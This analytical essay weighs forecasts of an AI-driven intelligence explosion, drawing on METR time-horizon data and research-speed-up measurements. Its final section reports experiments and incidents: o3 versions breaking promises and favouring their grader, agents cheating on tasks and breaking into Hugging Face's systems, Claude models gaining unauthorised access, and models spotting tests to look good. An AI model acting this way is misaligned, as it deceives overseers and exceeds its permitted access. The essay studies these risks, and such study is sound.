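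Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They paid titotal a $500 bounty, accepted that a graph they had publicised did not represent the model, and dropped one of their arguments for the accelerating curve. They still defended the curve itself. They thought it better to estimate an important factor by judgment than to leave it out, and argued that time horizons should grow faster at the long end because going from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks probably takes less new skill than going from one-day to ten-day tasks. They said that even someone certain the curve had no built-in acceleration should put the chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 above 10%. Lifland first wrote that the criticism would not move their median forecast significantly, then edited the reply to say that it might.

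*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* thanked titotal for the substance of the critique but argued that it sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. That seems fair for the parts that concern new conditions, where past data is of limited help. But titotal was right that the model's dates came largely from the forecasters' judgment, and that the simulations made them look more like measurements. The dates could still be right. AI progress in 2026 was faster than the later, corrected model predicted, so the forecasters' intuition has been more accurate than that model so far.

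### The models since December 2025

The *AI Futures Model* of December 2025 replaced the old timelines and takeoff models with a single one. Its inputs include computing power for training and for experiments, the number of human researchers, and estimates of how much AI helps them. It combines training computing power and software efficiency into "effective compute", and uses the time-horizon trend to estimate how much is needed to automate coding. The team runs many simulations with different settings.

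Each simulation passes through three stages. The first ends with full automation of coding. The second ends with a superhuman AI researcher, which must also match the best human researcher's taste. The third is the possible intelligence explosion, in which AI reaches the level of top experts and then superintelligence. In the model, superintelligence means AI whose lead over the best people is twice the lead those people have over the median professional, in virtually every cognitive task. The team says its conversion from skill at AI research to skill at everything else is very rough, so the last part of the simulation is the least reliable.

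With Lifland's median settings, the new model moved the projected arrival of the superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of the five years came from lowering the estimate of how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated. The old model had not properly accounted for diminishing returns, and a bug had exaggerated how much early AI systems helped. New settings, slower projected growth in computing power and staff, and the need for chips in experiments each added about another year. Titotal had run the old model backward and found a fault in the same part, the speed-ups before full automation. The developers had replied that they lacked time to study that section and that the speed-up seemed intuitively reasonable.

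The new simulations ranged from a takeoff lasting months to an intelligence explosion that stalled until more chips were available. Lifland's version gave a 26% chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence in under a year, and 43% in under three years. He raised these to 30% and 60% for his own forecast, mainly because the model left out the automation of chip-making and the wider economy. Kokotajlo also expected a faster takeoff than the model predicted, and he trusted its takeoff estimates less than its dates.

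Even the dates depended heavily on the uncertain assumption that the time-horizon trend was accelerating. When Kokotajlo assumed a plain exponential instead and changed nothing else, the forecast for automated coding moved five years later, to 2034.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project made the model less dependent on time horizons and began to simulate training runs. A company that discovers a better algorithm still has to train a model with it before that model can do better research. Including this delay made very fast takeoffs less likely. In his own forecast, Brendan Halstead, a co-author, also set a minimum of six months between automated coding and top-expert AI in a quarter of cases, to allow for steps that have to happen one after another and that the model might have missed.

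The November update was based mainly on the 1.7x speed-up that the team derived from METR's estimate. This speed-up applies to progress as a whole, and Lifland and colleagues stress that it requires much more than making staff 1.7 times as productive. Under the square-root rule used above, for example, the effective workforce would have to become 2.9 times as large.

To use the new figure, the team kept only the simulations that reached a 1.7x speed-up by November 2026. In these, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. The median moved later when the team also required a speed-up of only 1.2x in May 2026, because going from 1.2x to 1.7x in six months is slower growth than was typical of the simulations that reached 1.7x. A simpler projection of research taste gave July or September 2027, and one based on employees' reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028.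 Overall, the team put the chance of top-expert AI before 2028 at 35 to 65%, assuming no deliberate slowdown.

The agreement between these methods is only mildly reassuring. Any error in METR's estimate would carry over into the filtered simulations, which also come from a model that had given the present situation a very low probability. The authors looked for the reason but reached no firm conclusion. The simpler projections avoid that problem, but they assume that recent trends continue, and some rely on companies' own reports. They also estimate only when full automation starts. For the time from then to superintelligence, the update cites a simple model by Davidson, which gives about a year if a software-only explosion happens at all.

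### Erdil's objection

Ege Erdil thinks people are too confident in that condition. In the November debate he described the theory as a loop in which AI uses a fixed pool of chips, and a roughly fixed amount of real data, ever more efficiently. The loop has to continue through many orders of magnitude before it stops, and might deliver ten years of progress in six months. He told Patel that the evidence was too thin for high confidence in this, and put the chance at 10 to 20% over the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's view has changed a lot since 2025, when the description of an episode titled *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* said that he and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu did not consider an intelligence explosion plausible.

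Erdil is right that the evidence is thin. The published values of r fall on both sides of the threshold, and nobody has measured how well a large AI workforce performs with a fixed supply of chips. METR's finding shows that AI can speed up research while people still direct it and the supply of chips is growing, but not that improvements would keep coming faster if that supply were fixed.

Thin evidence doesn't justify a low probability, however. If r could easily be 0.7 or 2, the equation leaves it uncertain whether an explosion would follow full automation. Erdil's number makes more sense as the chance that full automation arrives within three years and that the feedback is both strong and lasting. It is also close to Davidson and Houlden's 20% for ten years of progress in one year, even though their estimate assumes that full automation has already happened.

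Kokotajlo's forecast could be right even with a smaller intelligence explosion. It requires only enough progress to get from automated research to AI that outperforms every human expert, which may be much less than ten years' worth. Davidson and Houlden give a 60% chance of three years of progress in one, which is closer to what his forecast requires. The forecast also depends on full automation arriving early enough. If the chance of that were 80%, for example, the chance of a quick explosion following it would have to be about 65% for the total to exceed 50%. The published estimates allow for this but don't imply it. Much of his confidence comes from his judgment that automated researchers will find ways around the remaining limits, as human researchers have repeatedly done over the past decade.

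Erdil also argues that misalignment would slow self-improvement. An AI that fakes research results or games its tests wastes chips and leaves its successors to build on bad findings. Companies would have to fix such behaviour to keep up the pace, which would give them a commercial reason to work on alignment. Halstead similarly wrote in August that progress might become "alignment bottlenecked" if AI gained technical skill faster than reliability. He added that these problems had already held back the measured speed-up, so a forecast based on that trend partly accounts for them.

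The point is a good one for misalignment that makes an AI's research worse. It is much weaker for an AI that does excellent research while pursuing its own goals, like Agent-4 in the AI 2027 scenario, because the company would see rapid progress and have little reason to stop. Commercial pressure might even make the problem harder to see, if companies trained away the failures that slowed them down and left the others in place.

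## Measurements of how close AI is to automating AI research

Kokotajlo's forecast of an early intelligence explosion depends on how soon AI can do AI research without people. The best models already do about as well as skilled professionals on technical tasks with a clear goal, and they are improving fast. They are much worse at judging which research is worth doing, and the evidence on whether they are getting better at it is mixed.

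### How METR measures time horizons

The most widely used measurement is METR's time horizon. The AI Futures Project has called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, a critique of the measure.

METR starts by timing people. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do self-contained tasks that a computer can mark, and it takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. Each AI model then gets six attempts at every task, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. From the results METR fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success at each task length, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The curve has this form:

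p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. If b is 1, for example, the model succeeds at 80% of tasks a quarter as long as its time horizon, and at 20% of tasks four times as long as its time horizon.

A time horizon of two hours refers to how long tasks take people, and the model usually finishes several times faster. The model doesn't have a 50% chance of completing every two-hour task, because its success varies from task to task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

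By early 2026 METR was running out of long tasks. In January, METR (2026) had measured how long humans took on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the others. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored about 12 hours, but Cotra reports a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR has since built a harder set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reports the results. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. Time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with the seven months METR had found for 2019 to 2025. On the coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried them.

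In January, Cotra forecast 24 hours for the end of the year, but by March had decided this was too low. The new result is close to the January forecast. The new tasks are harder, so the comparison is loose, but it is a reason to be careful about revising a forecast after a single impressive model.

### Where the trend leads

A working month is about 167 hours and a working year about 2,000. Going from 27 hours to a working year takes log2(2,000 / 27), or 6.2, doublings. The table shows when models would reach each length if the recent pace continued and if it fell back to the older one.

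| Task length | Doublings needed | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 2.6 | About 9 months, September 2027 | About 18 months, June 2028 |
| One working year | 6.2 | About 22 months, autumn 2028 | About 43 months, summer 2030 |

In April, Kokotajlo thought that fully automating coding would require a time horizon of about a year, which AI would reach in autumn 2028 on the steady trend. His November forecast gives slightly better than even odds that AI will do all AI research in 2027, which is harder than automating coding. The trend alone therefore doesn't support that forecast. Either the trend must accelerate further or a shorter time horizon must be enough. Kokotajlo has other evidence for an acceleration, from Anthropic.

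Errors in the doubling time matter more than errors in the current time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, which would move the working-year date by about two months. A systematic error in the human times could make the time horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings, or about four months. The doubling time could also change if METR had given its harder tasks to stronger people, but he could not test whether it had.

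Doubling the length of a task doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes. Some past doublings of the time horizon therefore took less improvement in ability than they seemed to. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling of task length. Today's models are far beyond the range, so this problem probably doesn't inflate the recent trend.

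Reaching a time horizon of a year in autumn 2028 would not amount to superintelligence, however, because a model would still fail half of the year-long tasks. On the illustrative curve above, models would reach an 80% success rate two doublings later, in spring 2029. The tasks also have answers that a computer can check, and METR says that models do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where companies can train models on automatically checked answers. The trend could also change over the next two years, slowing down if companies run short of chips or good training tasks, or speeding up if AI makes the research faster.

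Ramez Naam argues that the trend already overstates the length of tasks AI can do in real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if it also applied at 50% success and stayed constant, the date when time horizons reach a working year would slip by a year and a half, to spring 2030. Naam thinks the gap is growing, which would push the date back further.

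Part of the gap may come from how each side counts human time. METR times people who have never seen the project, and it warns that an experienced employee would often be faster. A task that METR counts as eight hours might therefore take an experienced employee two. This is unlikely to explain a factor of 33, and Naam is right that work in a company is messier than METR's tasks and that models are worse at it.

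### What OpenAI reports about its own research

OpenAI has the advantage of watching AI do real research. In September, it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI wants this system to work under human supervision, so meeting the target would not necessarily mean full automation in Kokotajlo's sense.

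OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on 18 November, gives more detailed figures. In October, the company's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

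OpenAI's researchers also use far more AI than they did a few months ago. The median researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day at list prices in mid-August, and $2,400 by the November report. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the bills of some top researchers reached $23,000 a day. This spending shows how useful researchers find the agents, or at least how freely the company lets them spend, but it doesn't measure how much extra research results.

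The same system can do several days' work but fails more than half of the tasks that take a few hours. The main difference is human help. In the September data, people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. An assistant that needs correcting can still save a researcher a lot of time, but after full automation nobody would be there to correct it.

A company's measurements of itself are most useful for showing change over time. If OpenAI used the same method in March and October, the doubling from 23% to 46% is good evidence of fast improvement. The percentages themselves are less certain. In the September analysis, an AI classifier decided whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with unclear outcomes. OpenAI's researchers also choose what to delegate, so the success rate overstates what the agents could do across all research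 if researchers mainly delegate tasks they expect to go well. It could also understate the improvement, if researchers hand over harder work as they come to trust the agents.

OpenAI admits that such figures are hard to interpret. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, for example, but the company also had more computing power than before. OpenAI expects the work that is hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' time and become the bottleneck. The company has an interest in appearing close to its target, but it also published the unflattering 25% figure.

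High-level planning made up very little of the agents' output. They mostly wrote code, gave technical help and monitored runs, while people set the priorities and decided which results to pursue. This could mean that agents plan badly, or only that researchers prefer to do the planning themselves.

### Tests of research judgement

Several tests suggest that the agents judge badly. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tests whether AI can recognise the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Across 92 pairs of proposals, the best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing.

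With only 92 pairs, a guessing model's score would typically vary by about five percentage points. The best model's 60% is therefore only weak evidence that it can judge proposals at all, but its gap with humans is harder to attribute to chance.

In November Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models and reported the results in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026). Two of the models scored near chance and one scored slightly below it. The test has too few pairs for that lower score to show that the model judges worse than random guessing. But if research judgement had improved as quickly as coding, the newer models should have scored clearly above 60%, and none of them did.

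METR's November tests also covered judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score, so poor performance today doesn't mean that progress has stopped.

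Epoch AI gave models work that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and marked it by the standards it applies to people (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In October the two best models scored 65% on average. In a later round with newer models, which Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none of the six met the standard for an employee. Epoch studies AI and doesn't build it, so these results are only indirect evidence about AI companies. They do show that a model can lead the benchmarks and still not be good enough to replace the person who plans a project.

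How much this matters depends on how much judgement AI research needs. Patel thinks a system can get far by persistently trying ideas. Some evidence supports this view, as AI agents have outperformed experienced researchers' ideas on alignment problems with a measurable score. But a system that tries many bad ideas wastes time on scarce chips.

*TASTE* is also a limited test of this because safety proposals are unusually hard to judge. The field has few agreed measures of success, and even humans match the labels only about three times in four. A model might be worse at judging safety proposals than at choosing between two ways of making training cheaper. Still, AI that builds its own successors would also need good judgement about safety.

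### How much AI already speeds up research

AI can speed up research long before it can do all of it. The newest direct measurement is a pilot experiment that METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reported on 30 November. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, both Anthropic models, and gave them eight hours of active work to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what Opus 4.6 users achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x.

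Random assignment is a strength of the pilot because it stopped the most eager or skilled people from all choosing the better model. But the pilot used only one task, with a result that was easy to measure in seconds of running time. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot measured how much a newer model adds to an older one, and the total benefit of AI could be much larger. It also can't measure how much faster a whole company progresses, because researchers spend time on many other things and have to wait for experiments.

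Asking researchers how much faster they work is easier but less reliable. AI tools slowed the programmers in METR's 2025 trial by 19%, but the programmers believed afterwards that the tools had made them 20% faster. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in a risk report because of such findings, the small sample and the way the company framed the questions.

Much of the November shift towards earlier dates came from a broader study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. Their estimate that the pace had doubled applies to well-specified tasks and is relative to March 2024 to October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

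The published case is based on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible explanation for the difference is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

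Outsiders can't check the most important evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact unpublished information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at the public models could see one jump and an otherwise unchanged pace. The acceleration is much clearer with the unreleased models included.

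Anthropic was more cautious in public than in private. In the public version of its August report, the company said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was only just below 2, and it thought a higher figure plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

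Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much faster researchers must be working if METR is right. She works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted evidence. Suppose better algorithms and more training chips normally contribute equally to progress, and only the algorithms speed up. Algorithms then have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, which takes nine times as much labour under the square-root rule. Cotra also allowed for somewhat smaller values, which gave a range of 4x to 9x. She raised her estimate to about 10x to account for diminishing returns.

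Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12x, and Cotra finds the agreement with her estimate striking. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because people judge their own speed badly and her estimate depends on many assumptions. If AI did part of a researcher's work instantly and left the rest unchanged, it would have to do 90% of the work to make the researcher ten times as fast. OpenAI's agents complete fewer than half of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided. Anthropic's unreleased models may be better, and agents get further when people steer them, but 10x still looks high. If it is too high, either AI is causing less of the acceleration than METR thinks, or labour matters more relative to chips than Cotra assumed.

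Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took the assessment as strong evidence that full automation will come sooner, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion will follow. The assessment is evidence against the view that a shortage of chips already prevents extra research labour from helping, but chips could still become the limit later, when AI supplies far more labour than today.

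Kokotajlo's dates therefore have better support than his expectation of what happens next, but the evidence for 2027 comes largely from one company's data. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and is plausibly close to fully automating it by the end of that year. METR's time-horizon trend gives a much later date for year-long tasks. For Todd to be right, AI would have to take over the planning and judgement that people still supply at OpenAI within about a year, and the *TASTE* results show no sign of that yet.

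## Experiments and incidents that bear on losing control of AI

If AI takes over the planning and judgement in AI research, its goals will matter a great deal. Kokotajlo expects them to differ from what its developers intended. Developers can't write a goal into a modern AI system, and they have no reliable way to check which goals it picked up in training. He also points out that current systems sometimes report work they did not do, even though the companies that make them don't want this.

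An older experiment shows how training can produce the wrong goal without anyone noticing. Researchers rewarded an AI for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level, and the AI learned to run to the right. As long as the coin stayed there, the AI behaved exactly like one whose goal was the coin. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues cite this case in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) because they suspect that language models also learn a substitute for the intended goal.

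False reports of work are part of a wider pattern. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* says that current AIs routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing code that works only for the test cases or playing down problems. The paper describes this misbehaviour as still somewhat incoherent. The misbehaviour may be a collection of bad habits that developers can train away one at a time, or the start of a general drive to score well, which would be much harder to remove.

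### Teaching o3 what its grader wants

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, an automatic grader scores the results, and training reinforces the behaviour that scored well. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or whatever the grader rewards, which Højmark and colleagues call reward-seeking. Both usually lead to the same behaviour, so the researchers, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, changed what a model believed about its grader and measured whether its behaviour changed too.

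They used four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. To change a version's beliefs, they trained it further on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one set, for example, the grader rewarded single quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leadership wanted double ones. A second copy of the same version got the opposite set. The measure of reward-seeking was the difference between the two copies:

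gap = (rate of single quotes when the grader wants them) − (rate of single quotes when leadership wants them)

A positive gap means that the model favours the grader's preference over the users'. The design requires the two parties to conflict because a model that learned only about the grader's taste might infer that users shared it, and comply to please them. The documents also described what each party wanted but not how any AI had behaved, so the model had no behaviour to imitate.

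The researchers repeated this for three harmless matters of coding style and for every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law, which served as a control. They then ran the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, later versions sided with the grader more. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so they had not simply become more responsive to anything they read. The trend was clear on some sets of tasks and mixed on others, and the researchers do not know why.

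They also tested honesty by making the model promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then giving it a coding task it could not finish without that tool. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and leadership demanded honesty. The other set reversed these demands. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
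|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before the researchers changed its beliefs, so the documents did not make it dishonest. It became honest when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, even though leadership in that case wanted the task finished. In both cases, it did what it believed the grader rewarded. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar result.

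To check the method, the researchers trained three other models, each to please one known party. The method usually identified the right party, but on three of four sets of tasks it indicated that the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers think they trained that model less successfully than the others. The method might also be biased towards the grader, but a constant bias would not explain why the gap grew during o3's training. The method also gave sensible results for models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. In one, the average gap on a matter of coding style rose from 33 to 86 points. In another, it rose only from 2 to 15, which matched Redwood's view that the model had learned to cheat only weakly, according to *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the researchers' shorter account.

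The experiment is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce the kind of goal Kokotajlo worries about, and that more such training can make the problem worse. It is weaker evidence about the products people use, because it followed a single training run, tested mostly coding, and left out the safety training that companies add before release. It shows the problem safety training has to correct, but not how much of that problem remains afterwards.

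### Why varied training may spread reward-seeking

A trick that works on one kind of task gets stronger only when the model trains on that kind of task. Reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader will reward, can help on every kind. Suppose each round of training makes whatever helped 1% stronger, and reward-seeking starts out 10,000 times weaker than each trick. After 1,000 rounds on one kind of task, reward-seeking and the trick for that task have grown equally, so the trick is still 10,000 times stronger. If the rounds are split evenly among 20 kinds of task, each trick gets 50 rounds and becomes 1.6 times as strong. Reward-seeking gets all 1,000 and becomes about 21,000 times as strong, just enough to overtake the tricks.

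Van der Weij and colleagues, from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, published a mathematical framework for such competition in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026). It predicts that, for the same total computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. An earlier toy model in *Physics of RL* gave a similar result. In that model, the rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more varied the training had to be for it to win, and the relationship was close to a power law.

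The o3 experiment does not test this prediction, because the researchers did not compare more and less varied training. By the same logic, good traits such as honesty should also spread if they earn high scores on every task. But graders can't always tell an honest answer from a convincing one, and when they can't, the honest answer scores no higher. Developers usually correct a narrow bad habit by training the model on a wider range of situations. Højmark and colleagues warn that this may fail against reward-seeking, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader will reward gets full marks in the new situations too.

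### What has happened outside controlled experiments

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems without permission. OpenAI disclosed this at the end of the month. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), who campaign against superintelligence, write in their post *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the incident turned out to be much worse than OpenAI's first announcements had implied.

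The same post describes OpenAI's agents cooperating over the summer to cheat on their tasks. If they broke into Hugging Face for the same reason, they were probably after a good score rather than freedom. In *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), the journalist Glyn Moody objects to the word "rogue" because it treats software as a person and obscures the real issues. The word does suggest a rebellion, but the intrusion happened whatever the agents' aim was, and OpenAI did not intend to build agents that would break into another company for a better score.

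Anthropic's incidents are harder to interpret. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected Claude to the real internet. A model that attacks a system it believes is a practice target is doing what the testers asked, but it is much more worrying if the model finds evidence that the target is real and carries on.

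Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the set-up explained the incidents better than misaligned goals did, but later walked it back, according to a list of criticisms quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled this better.

Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. The company found the fourth, from January, while assembling transcripts for METR in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Such incidents therefore seem rare, though less rare than that total suggests, because only 9.2 million of the transcripts contained possible signs of internet access. The fourth case also shows that a company can overlook a serious incident in its own records for months.

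### Where METR and Anthropic disagreed

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The section on misalignment mainly covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. Anthropic rates the risk from misalignment as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

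Anthropic argues in part that the models probably lack strong abilities that they could hide, and that its safeguards would probably stop a misaligned model from causing a catastrophe. It also calls it very unlikely that a model is severely and broadly misaligned without anyone having noticed. It bases this on four arguments, each of which alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The arguments draw on its experience with earlier models, its experience with adversarially designed training, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of them.

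Several modest arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they would not all fail for the same reason. Suppose the odds of hidden misalignment start at 1 to 1, and each argument divides them by three. Four independent arguments bring the odds down to 1 to 81, a chance of about 1%. If all four depend on the same observation, the odds fall only to 1 to 3, a chance of 25%. Anthropic's arguments are probably partly independent. Earlier models' good behaviour and current models' good test results could both come from models that recognise what a grader wants. Anthropic acknowledges part of this problem by listing as a limitation of its case that models may notice tests more often than it believes.

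Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR questioned the method but agreed that the risk was low. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could examine its reasoning but could not check the underlying facts. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or cut parts of it, but it cut nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

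METR had far better access on automated research, where the disagreement was about whether the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This matters for control because a company that recognises the threshold too late has less time to prepare for AI that does most of its research.

METR had agreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's February report on automated research but rejected the evidence for it. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", and relied instead on other evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 was not capable enough to automate research in key fields. That was a sensible reason to think the model safe in this respect, but it is not evidence about the model's goals, and it will no longer apply once models can automate that research.

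### Using AI to fix AI

AI can also speed up the search for solutions. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026) that AI agents working as alignment researchers at Anthropic had reduced ten measurable failures in small open models. The failures included deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

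This is probably the most encouraging result for people who doubt Kokotajlo's forecast. He expects hundreds of thousands of AI researchers to make AI more capable very quickly, but a company could assign many of them to safety instead. If progress on alignment mainly requires many attempts, it could speed up too.

However, the result depends on a measurable failure. If a new method halves the measured rate of deception, the model may deceive people half as often, or it may have become better at recognising when it is being tested. The o3 experiment helps by turning a hidden tendency into a number that researchers can try to reduce, but if developers trained models to lower that number, they would face the same uncertainty. People or AI systems would also have to decide which safety ideas to pursue, and models still do poorly at that on the *TASTE* test.

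Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a neural network, could reduce this dependence on behaviour. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8 contained internal signs that the model was aware of a grader, even where neither the instructions nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training scores, which suggests that the representation was influencing what the model did.

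In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's team had moved from trying to explain neural networks completely, which had proved difficult, to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. The team is making progress on translating a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools in production. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. Eighteen months from December 2026 is mid-2028, so if Kokotajlo is right about 2027, some of this work would arrive after people most needed it.

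### Whether good behaviour will last

Erdil is more reassured by how AI systems behave now. Over a billion people talk to chatbots, and the systems mostly treat them well. If training regularly produced hostile goals, so much use would probably have revealed more signs of them. The o3 results do not refute this, because they come from versions without safety training. The models people use behave better than those versions, which suggests that safety training helps, although it may partly teach models when to behave well.

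Kokotajlo replies that good behaviour in tests becomes weak evidence as AI systems learn to recognise the tests. For example, suppose a model has an even chance of being misaligned, and an aligned model always passes a test. If a misaligned model passes 40% of the time, a pass raises the chance that the model is aligned from 50% to 71% (0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4)). If a misaligned model recognises the test and passes 95% of the time, a pass raises the chance only to 51%.

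Models sometimes recognise tests and deliberately try to look good on them. Højmark and colleagues show one example in which a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that choice. They selected their examples, so these don't show how often this happens. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the o3 versions wrote about graders in 30 to 32% of runs but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42%. Someone who read only the models' reasoning would probably have missed some of those cases.

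Kokotajlo's argument is less effective against Erdil's evidence, because most of that evidence comes from ordinary use, where a model has less reason to suspect a test. A chatbot helping someone rewrite a letter is probably not faking good behavior, but it also has almost nothing to gain by behaving badly. Cases in which a model could gain something by breaking a rule and expects not to be caught are more informative, but people have far fewer of them to learn from. The Hugging Face incident, which went badly, may be one of them.

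Erdil's evidence should therefore lower the estimated chance that current models have broadly hostile goals. It is much weaker evidence that a model that helps people today would still do so when rules hindered its task or when it designed its own successor.

### What present systems can show about superintelligence

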